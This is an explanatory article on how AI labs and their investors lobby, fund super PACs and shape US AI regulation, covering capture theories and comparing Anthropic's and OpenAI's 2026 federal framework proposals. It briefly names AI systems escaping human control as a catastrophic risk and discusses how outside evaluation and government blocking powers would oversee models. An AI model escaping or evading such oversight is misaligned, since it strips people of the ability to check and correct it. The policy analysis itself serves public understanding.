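# How rival AI labs and their investors try to shape AI regulation, and how to judge a lab's support for it

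## The companies, their investors and the rules they are fighting over

A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier developers or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Since about 2023 they have competed over the law as well as over customers. They lobby Congress and state legislatures and help write bills. Their executives, staff and investors pay for election advertising, sometimes on opposite sides of the same race. Most of the labs have also said at some point that they support regulation.

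A lab's statement that it supports regulation carries little information by itself, but people still have to decide how to respond to it. A legislator wants to know whether the lab's endorsement is a reason to vote for a bill. A journalist has to decide whether the lab is advocating safeguards or asking for a favour for its business. An employee may have joined because of what the company said about safety, and a voter may learn of the dispute from a leaflet by a committee with an appealing name. What each of them should conclude depends a good deal on which rule the lab means, who gains from that rule, and what the lab did when the rule was close to becoming law.

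### Who the companies are and who owns them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Greg Brockman is its president. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement announced on October 28, 2025, in which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. At that time, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

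Those percentages have since changed. At the end of March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), though $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If all the money arrives, the new shares will make up about a seventh of the company, and the stake of any existing shareholder who bought none of them will shrink by about a seventh. That would leave the Foundation with about 22% and Microsoft with about 23%, though these are estimates from the size of the round, and OpenAI may have issued other shares. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts SoftBank's own stake at approximately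 13% after its latest $30 billion investment. The dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's power to choose the board, which comes from special rights rather than the size of its stake.

Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google holds 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. None of those shares carries a vote. The seven co-founders keep control through a single special-class share held by a company they organised. Amazon also has convertible notes that would raise its holding to 23.6% if it converted them all.

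The other three frontier developers are part of larger businesses. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models for Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Meta, which owns Facebook, for years released its Llama models as open-weight, meaning it published their trained parameters so that anyone could run or alter them. It has had an obvious interest in how the law treats such models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it, started xAI. It now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

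Two more firms come up throughout the story. Nvidia designs the chips on which most developers train and run their models, and demand for them has made it the most valuable company in the world. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026) lists it as one of six investors that led OpenAI's 2026 round. It has also invested in many smaller AI companies.

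Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so these firms don't divide neatly into two camps. Google owns a large part of Anthropic while selling Gemini to many of the same customers. The stakes differ a lot in size. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Google each committed $10 billion to a private sale of Anthropic stock alongside the public offering. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $10 billion buys less than 1% of Anthropic, whereas Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of OpenAI.

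Their stakes also don't give Amazon and Google a say in Anthropic's politics, because they cannot outvote its founders on anything, including a Senate bill. They do have commercial weight. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Lichtenberg found that sales through the big cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic therefore has reasons to listen to its suppliers about legislation, but ownership figures can't show whether it does.

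OpenAI faces a different pressure because it is still raising private money. It has delayed its public offering to the first half of 2027 and cut its fundraising target after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### The rules in dispute

"AI regulation" covers at least five kinds of rule, and a company can want one of them while fighting another.

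A transparency law makes developers publish how they manage the dangers of their models and report serious incidents to the government. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and California's SB 53 are examples. These laws mostly leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. Pressure on the developer comes from outsiders, who can read its published plan, compare it with a competitor's and complain when the developer departs from it.

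Required testing goes further, because someone has to examine the model as well as the paperwork. For example, a developer might be barred from releasing a model until an outside laboratory had checked whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme in September 2025, with the Department of Energy in charge. Independent assessment is a broader term that also covers audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan. Much of the argument is about who picks the assessor, who pays, how much access the assessor gets, and whether a bad result stops the release or is only recorded in a report.

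Liability determines who pays after something has gone wrong. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, for example, the parents might sue the developer for damages. Under a negligence standard they must show that the company was careless, which strict liability does not require. Officials don't have to specify precautions in advance, because the prospect of a lawsuit is supposed to make the company take them. That works less well for very large harms. A developer cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds that amount. Legislators can also limit liability by shielding developers that have met certain conditions.

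Export controls restrict what American firms may sell abroad. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. Chip makers such as Nvidia lose sales as a result, but American labs may benefit when a Chinese competitor has less computing power, so Nvidia and its customers can easily disagree about the controls.

Much of the political money is about preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. A federal law providing that no state may require AI developers to publish safety plans would void the central parts of the New York and California laws. Congress also has milder options, such as setting a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or a maximum that they may not (a ceiling). It can also bar state regulation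 without setting any federal standard, which people in this debate usually call a moratorium. The scope of a preemption clause matters as much as its strictness. Because most American injury law is state law, a broadly worded clause could block lawsuits over harm from chatbots as well as safety-plan requirements.

A president can use an executive order to have the Justice Department sue a state or to attach conditions to some federal grants, but the state's law stands until a court or Congress overrides it.

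Supporters of a single national rule argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and would otherwise face fifty sets of duties. Political committees opposed to the RAISE Act warned in an advert of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as quoted in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report republished by the Ohio public radio station WYSU. The burden depends on whether the states contradict or copy one another, since complying with two near-identical reporting laws costs a large company little more than complying with one. Public First Action, a nonprofit that Anthropic funds, opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for it to accept preemption if the safeguards are adequate. The dispute is therefore mostly about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. A lab's support for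 "a federal standard" reveals very little about its position unless the lab also says how strict the standard would be and which state laws it would override.

### Four ways to influence a law

Direct lobbying means paying people to meet legislators and officials and argue the company's case. Federal law requires companies to report what they spend and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to a count by the reform group Issue One, cited by WYSU. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double its year-earlier total.

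Companies' lawyers also suggest wording to a bill's sponsor, and the company may later publicly support or oppose the result. The suggested edits are often not public, which makes the company harder to judge, because a lab can weaken a bill and then endorse it.

Election spending is meant to influence who holds office. Most of the spending over AI rules goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they disclose donors and don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman are the main funders of one network, Leading the Future, which wants national AI standards and opposes stricter rules. Anthropic funds the rival network, Public First. The spending can matter even when it doesn't decide a race. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the industry whom NPR interviewed, thinks a major purpose is to warn other candidates what could happen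 to them.

Estimates of the total differ because people count different things. NPR reported that AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, in an article last updated in mid-July 2026. Campaign Legal Center arrived at more than $180 million by September, but it counted what companies and individuals had given to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Neither source is wholly detached, since Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR, as NPR discloses, and Campaign Legal Center wants to end unlimited political spending. The sums are still useful, but they don't establish that the money caused the policies, as the Center implies when it talks of policies "bought and paid for".

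Companies and the groups they fund run public campaigns to influence opinion more than to win a particular vote or seat. They buy issue adverts, publish policy proposals, commission polls and organise open letters. Sometimes the sponsor hides its role so that the message seems to come from ordinary people, a practice known as astroturfing.

### Timeline

Federal AI legislation had stalled by the summer of 2026. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties. In the meantime, most developments have come from the states, the White House and the election campaigns.

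- May 16, 2023: Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, and calls for independent audits.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden orders developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revokes the order on January 20, 2025.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm.
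- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's transparency law.
- October 2025: Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, enters a Democratic primary for Congress. OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- December 2025: Trump directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
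- February 2026: Anthropic announces its first gift to Public First Action.
- June 23, 2026: Bores finishes second in the primary, after groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent heavily against and for his campaign.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading. OpenAI remains private.
- January 2027: The new Congress takes office, with the federal questions about preemption, testing and liability still open.

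## Working out which companies gain from a rule

Almost any rule on AI will cost some companies more than others. A company that pays less than its competitors can gain overall, so a lab may have a business reason to want a rule that costs it money. Economists explained how this works in one article from 1971 and two from 1983, and most accusations that a lab is using regulation to increase its profits draw on at least one of them.

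### Three accounts of why companies want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate them to protect the public. He considered rules that really hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, to be exceptions.

The state can coerce people, which no company can. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek limits on new competitors, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. His example was the quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost American consumers $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion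 in cash, except that they would have had to split it with every new refinery.

Stigler also tested the idea on state weight limits for lorries, which were taking business from the railways by the early 1930s. He found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. The pattern fits his theory, though it shows only that the limits matched the interests of farmers and railways.

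Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that established labs will prefer a licensing system to a subsidy and will want rules against close substitutes such as open-weight models. It also predicts that small firms will have more influence in politics than in the market, which people who cite Stigler tend to leave out. For example, the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. So legislators will probably exempt small AI developers, whatever the big labs want.

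People now call Stigler's idea regulatory capture, but he never used that phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A ProMarket essay written fifty years after Stigler's article praises it but lists overclaiming as its first weakness, using the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) also considers people who support a rule for unselfish reasons. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones. Some feared that economists like him would get rid of these rules. He compared this with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers like them because they close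 their competitors for the day. The two groups can support the same law without ever meeting, and the Baptists can be sincere.

In AI, the obvious candidates for the Baptists are people who worry about catastrophic accidents. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that established labs face stiff competition, that public fear of AI gives them cover to seek rules, and that those rules will burden smaller firms. It grants that many safety advocates are sincere, but it argues from incentives and does not identify a rule that a lab has used in this way. The theory applies equally well to companies that want no rules, which can rely on people who sincerely worry about start-ups or about losing to China.

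Yandle expected these alliances to break down when technology changes, because a rule written around one way of doing business can later hamper the firm it used to protect. AI methods change quickly, so a lab's support for a rule may not last a year.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company profits from making its competitors more expensive. They imagined one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals. A rule raises everyone's costs, the rivals produce less, and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if

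k × (increase in the rivals' marginal cost) > (increase in its own average cost)

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and k is the share of the rivals' extra cost that ends up in the price if the dominant firm keeps its own output steady. Suppose that a rule adds $2 a unit to the rivals' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. The dominant firm gains only if more than half of the $2 reaches the price. If customers have nowhere else to go, k is close to 1, and if they leave as soon as the price rises, it is close to zero.

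This makes the strategy harder in AI than it sounds. Customers who can switch to a free open-weight model, or to a foreign one outside the rule's reach, keep k low. Much of the cost of an AI safety law is also fixed. A lab pays the same for a required compliance team whether it has a thousand customers or a billion, so the cost of serving one more customer barely changes. In the economic model, a fixed cost helps the dominant firm only if it makes rivals quit or stay out of the market. The rules to look for are therefore those that a rival cannot afford or physically cannot obey. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

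### What researchers have found in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more strictly than everyday usage does. The policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it. This excludes bad laws that no company lobbied for, as well as good laws that a company did lobby for.

In January and February 2024, researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those three doubted it. One said that labs weren't yet trying to build barriers to competitors because they weren't making money from their products, and another said that such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs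 a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, since the leading labs now sell to businesses worldwide. The second is still some reason to doubt that compliance costs keep out start-ups, because a start-up that can't afford $20 million for compliance can't afford to train a frontier model either.

Later work mostly agrees that weak regulation is the more likely result of industry influence. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use their own safety techniques to influence the law and head off outside oversight. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies capture policy and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. This count depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover, and Birhane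 and colleagues say it doesn't measure how much capture there is.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for regulatory capture in the 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US federal agencies on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, contrary to the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. This counts against capture through public comments, the most visible channel. It is little evidence either way about private meetings, a form of advocacy that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

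### A worked example

Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year for staff, testing and reports. The figure is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law exempts firms under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $200 million | 10% | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the law would take a tenth of the smallest firm's revenue but a negligible share of the largest firm's. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, seems to have had a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a study by Frey and Presidente, who found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and hit smaller firms disproportionately. Johnson and colleagues found that websites moved their business to the larger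 technology vendors. None of the studies the paper summarises put a value on the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the law was worth having.

The exemption frees the $200 million firm from the rule, and no firm still covered would pay more than 4% of its revenue, the share for a firm exactly on the $500 million line. A large lab that hoped to use this law against competitors could burden only its near-peers and other big developers, including any that release open-weight models.

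The percentages may not matter for an open-weight developer. If a rule required developers to watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model within a day, a lab that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but a company that has let thousands of strangers download its model could not, however much it spent.

The example also assumes that everyone starts from scratch. If one lab already does most of what the law requires, it might have to spend only $2 million more while its closest rival spends the full $20 million.

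### Five questions to ask of any bill

1. Whom does the bill cover? The answer is usually in a threshold, which may depend on revenue or on the computing power used in training. It helps to write down the names of the companies above it. Labs propose different thresholds, and a small change can add or remove a competitor.

2. Which of those companies already comply? A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors have to match them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology companies promoting their own internal practices as standards while knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to meet them.

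3. Who is exempt? An exemption can be worth more than the rest of the bill. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the French lab Mistral, for which a former minister, Cédric O, lobbied to get an exemption into the EU's AI Act.

4. Who writes the standard? If a bill tells companies to follow "industry best practice", the companies that define the practice have in effect written part of the law. An agency may also listen to groups outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies have reasons of their own to slow AI down, and could push a central regulator towards protecting them.

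5. Whom does the bill shield from lawsuits or from state law? A company that spends $20 million on compliance and avoids $100 million in expected damages is $80 million better off, even if none of its competitors loses a cent. All of the large labs could share a gain like that, so the fact that rivals agree on a bill is no evidence that it's against their interests.

### An investor with a stake in many companies

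Andreessen Horowitz owns parts of OpenAI and many small companies, so its interest in a rule depends on the rule's combined effect on all of them.

An imaginary investor owns 1% of one large lab and 10% of each of twenty start-ups. A law that costs every developer $20 million a year would cost the investor $200,000 through the lab and $40 million through the start-ups. If the law exempts firms under $500 million, the investor avoids the $40 million loss. On compliance costs alone, the investor would be expected to lobby hard for an exemption and have little reason to continue once it is granted.

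The firm could have other reasons to stay interested. Venture capital depends on a few companies becoming enormous, and those companies would cross the threshold. Many start-ups build products on open-weight models, so a rule that discouraged companies from releasing them would raise start-ups' costs even if the rule didn't apply to start-ups. State laws on how businesses use AI, or lawsuits over what a chatbot told a customer, could affect small companies directly. The firm therefore has reasons to want preemption and limits on liability, and to worry that a narrow law will be expanded.

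Andreessen Horowitz's investments in start-ups don't give it a reason to oppose every strict rule, since a law that burdened only Google and Meta might help those start-ups. In 2023 the firm promised to fund candidates who shared its views and to oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If the officials were right, the firm opposed more regulation than its investments gave it reason to, which suggests that its partners also believe what they say about regulation.

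### Anthropic and Nvidia on chip exports

Export controls are an unusually clear case because Anthropic's and Nvidia's interests conflict. In spring 2025 Anthropic called for tighter limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bellies and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia publicly rebuked Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). An Nvidia spokesperson said American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" (PYMNTS, *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*).

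The controls cost Nvidia sales. They require nothing of Anthropic and hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, whose R1 model had surprised the American industry that January. Both companies' positions were predictable just from how they make money.

For that reason, neither position helps much in deciding whether the controls are a good idea. That depends on how many chips get through anyway and how much a shortage slows Chinese labs. Despite their disagreement, Nvidia now owns part of Anthropic.

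### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture in AI came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

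The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He defended the company's support for SB 53, California's transparency law, as a practical step while Congress did nothing. According to The Decoder, he said the law's drafters had aimed it only at companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

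The claim about state laws is too strong. The R Street Institute, which shares Sacks's worries about capture, counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in a single year, far more than one company could be behind. Anthropic did influence particular bills. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Anthropic first raised concerns about California's SB 1047, then helped shape the final version, and later said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted stricter rules regardless of their drawbacks would not have started with objections.

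Amodei's answer holds for start-ups, because those under the threshold escape the law's main duties. But Anthropic could still gain an advantage over companies of its own size. It had published a safety plan in 2023, so a law requiring such plans would cost it little extra. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar plans by 2024, and Google can spread the cost over a far larger business. Any advantage Anthropic got from SB 53 must therefore have been small.

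Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic wants rules that only it can easily meet, and that would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. (The DMV is the state office that issues American driving licences.) The worked example suggests the opposite about cost, because the biggest companies can best absorb a fixed expense. Sacks's point about open-source models is stronger, because a licence to release a model would be close to the control over entry that Stigler described, and an open-weight developer might never qualify. The accusation is therefore much more plausible against a licensing law than against SB 53, and anyone repeating it should say which law they think Anthropic is exploiting.

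Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he and Anthropic were being hypocritical. He and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles, while Anthropic professed fear of AI as it raised billions to build it. Wei and colleagues had already doubted the sincerity of some companies' accusations of capture because the accusations suited those companies, but Sacks could still be right even if his accusation serves his interests.

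### Why an interest doesn't settle the matter

Whether the Sunday closing law is good or bad does not depend on whether bootleggers profit from it. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar point about Stigler's theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Requiring companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective may be good for patients on balance, even though it favours large drug companies over small ones. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's related point that a rule matching one group's wishes is not enough to establish capture.

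A lab's interest in a rule doesn't show that its support is insincere. Anthropic's founders could believe that AI is dangerous and also profit from a law that treats it as dangerous, just as a smoke alarm maker can really be worried about fires. Competing labs may sincerely want the same rule because each is afraid of being undercut if it takes precautions alone.

A lab's endorsement of a rule is less informative when the lab stands to profit from it. Suppose such a lab would endorse the rule 90% of the time if it were good for the public and 80% of the time if it were bad. Its endorsement should multiply your odds that the rule is good by only 1.125 (0.9 divided by 0.8). Now suppose the rule would cost the lab money, so it would endorse a good one 30% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. Its endorsement should then multiply your odds by six. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the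 difference is large enough that it's worth finding out whether a lab would gain or lose from a bill before giving the lab credit for supporting it.

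## Comparing the federal rules that rival labs propose

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for a federal AI law in June 2026, eight days apart. Both plans focus on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Both would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders examine their work. The companies disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous model and how much state law should remain in force.

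OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that already tests some models by voluntary agreement. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) relies more on private evaluators and leaves enforcement to a government agency it doesn't name. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have their own interests in federal law, so a position Anthropic and OpenAI share isn't necessarily the industry's.

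| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | "Large frontier developers" and "the most capable frontier models", with no numbers |
| Required before release | The developer's own tests, with a summary published on release | A CAISI evaluation, once CAISI has the capacity |
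| Who checks | At least one independent evaluator, engaged by the developer | CAISI before release, a private auditor every year, and certified assessors periodically |
| Who can stop a release | Possibly an agency or a court, on limited grounds | Only the developer |
| Penalties | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, at no stated rate | "Enforceable consequences", not specified |
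| State laws | Stay in force unless Congress passes something at least as strong, and then give way only narrowly | Give way on "the same frontier safety risks" once a federal framework is in place |
| Open-weight models | No specific provision | No specific provision |
| Internal use | Six-monthly risk reports include internal models that are substantially riskier than those on offer | Periodic assessments, but no evaluation before internal use |

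Both companies also published shorter accounts of their proposals, and a legislator who read only these would expect stricter laws than the full plans outline. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wants the law to require CAISI evaluations, but does not mention that CAISI could not stop a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents authority to "block or deter" dangerous models as a central demand, although it adds that governments could start with something lighter. The full framework presents that authority as a menu of "possible approaches".

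### Which developers the rules would cover

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A developer must also have $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

The revenue figure matches the one in California's SB 53, but Anthropic adds the spending test. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but sold nothing would escape a threshold based on revenue alone. Under Anthropic's version, it would have to comply once its research budget passed $1 billion and it trained a large enough model. This closes a gap, because a model can be dangerous before anybody buys it. It also brings the best-funded challengers under the rules before they have any income, though compliance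 costing $20 million a year would take only 2% of a $1 billion research budget.

The framework would place no obligations on a firm that spent $400 million on research and earned $100 million from AI, however dangerous its model. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. It doesn't define "AI-derived revenue", which could be hard to separate from an advertising or cloud business's other revenue, but Google and Meta would meet the spending test anyway.

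OpenAI gives no figures for its thresholds. Its annual audits would apply to "large frontier developers", its government evaluations to "the most capable frontier models", and its periodic assessments to developers "above specified capability thresholds". Congress could set a different threshold for each. OpenAI wants to build on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, so it may have their thresholds in mind.

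The missing numbers make it hard to judge whether the plan would protect established labs. Khan (2026) raises this problem in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the top tier. OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but Khan objects that nobody can check the promise until OpenAI or Congress sets the threshold and decides who pays.

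### What would happen to a new model

Suppose a lab finishes a powerful model in March, uses it internally until June and then puts it on sale.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the model and its safeguards before the June release. If CAISI found serious dangers, the lab would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but it could still release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could go ahead "without penalty". The requirement would begin only when CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI doesn't say who would decide this.

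Under Anthropic's plan, a lab would test its own models and publish a summary, known as a system card, when each model went on sale. At least every six months, the lab would publish a report on the risks from its models, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the latest report. The plan wouldn't require an evaluator to finish examining a new model before its release.

The government could step in if the lab had skipped one of these steps, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or got too little time or access. It could also act if either the lab or the evaluator found that the model as deployed posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The government could fine the lab, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

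OpenAI is therefore proposing that the government check models before release, without the power to block them. Anthropic would let the government block releases but would not require it to check models first. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Anthropic's framework has no equivalent step, so it is weaker than the FAA testing regime to which Khan likens it. For the same reason, and because the only licences it mentions are for evaluators, the framework also falls well short of the "DMV for AI" that David Sacks accused Dario Amodei of wanting.

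Critics of OpenAI's plan most often object that it includes no power to stop a model's release. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a complaint that the plan leaves unclear what should happen if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to deploy. Khan considers the evaluation closer to advisory than mandatory. She accepts that it is legitimate to avoid giving one government office a veto over releases, and that publicity and lawsuits may be enough for most risks. But they are a poor answer to an engineered pandemic, because damages paid afterwards don't undo it.

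Khan is more critical of the missed-deadline rule, because an overloaded CAISI would let models through when it was least able to examine them. A draft House bill implies a CAISI budget of roughly $100 million a year, from which it would have to hire people the labs pay far more. She suggests a temporary extension when CAISI runs late, which would delay a lab without creating a permanent veto.

One of Anthropic's proposed safeguards against government overreach would weaken the agency's power to block models, because the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. If the lab and its evaluator both concluded that a model was safe enough, the agency could not block it on the ground that they were wrong. The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on the evaluator, which the lab chooses.

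Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that an industry fund could pay them, but it wouldn't require any of these measures. Khan raises the same problem with OpenAI's annual auditors, whom the audited company hires and pays. She points out that there are only about five frontier labs, few enough for government employees to do the assessments themselves. Private assessors make more sense in a field with too many companies for a government office to handle. Anthropic also considers a government evaluator ideal, and thinks one might eventually replace private evaluators.

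A recent assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how independent evaluation works when the lab agrees to it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

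That may well be true, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators comment publicly on whether redactions were appropriate, the kind of disclosure METR made. OpenAI would allow "appropriate redactions" for trade secrets and security. Khan wants the regulator to hold a confidential, unredacted copy and someone to settle disputes over what a lab may hide, which would have helped METR's readers more than the right to comment.

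### Fines, lawsuits and state laws

Anthropic wants fines to grow with a company's worldwide revenue, so that a large lab can't treat them as a minor expense. It doesn't propose a percentage, though the percentage determines whether the fines matter. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 0.01% would be $5 million, and a fine of 4% would be $2 billion. If compliance cost $20 million a year, the lab might choose to pay the $5 million fine instead. OpenAI asks for enforceable consequences but doesn't say whether they should be fines or something else.

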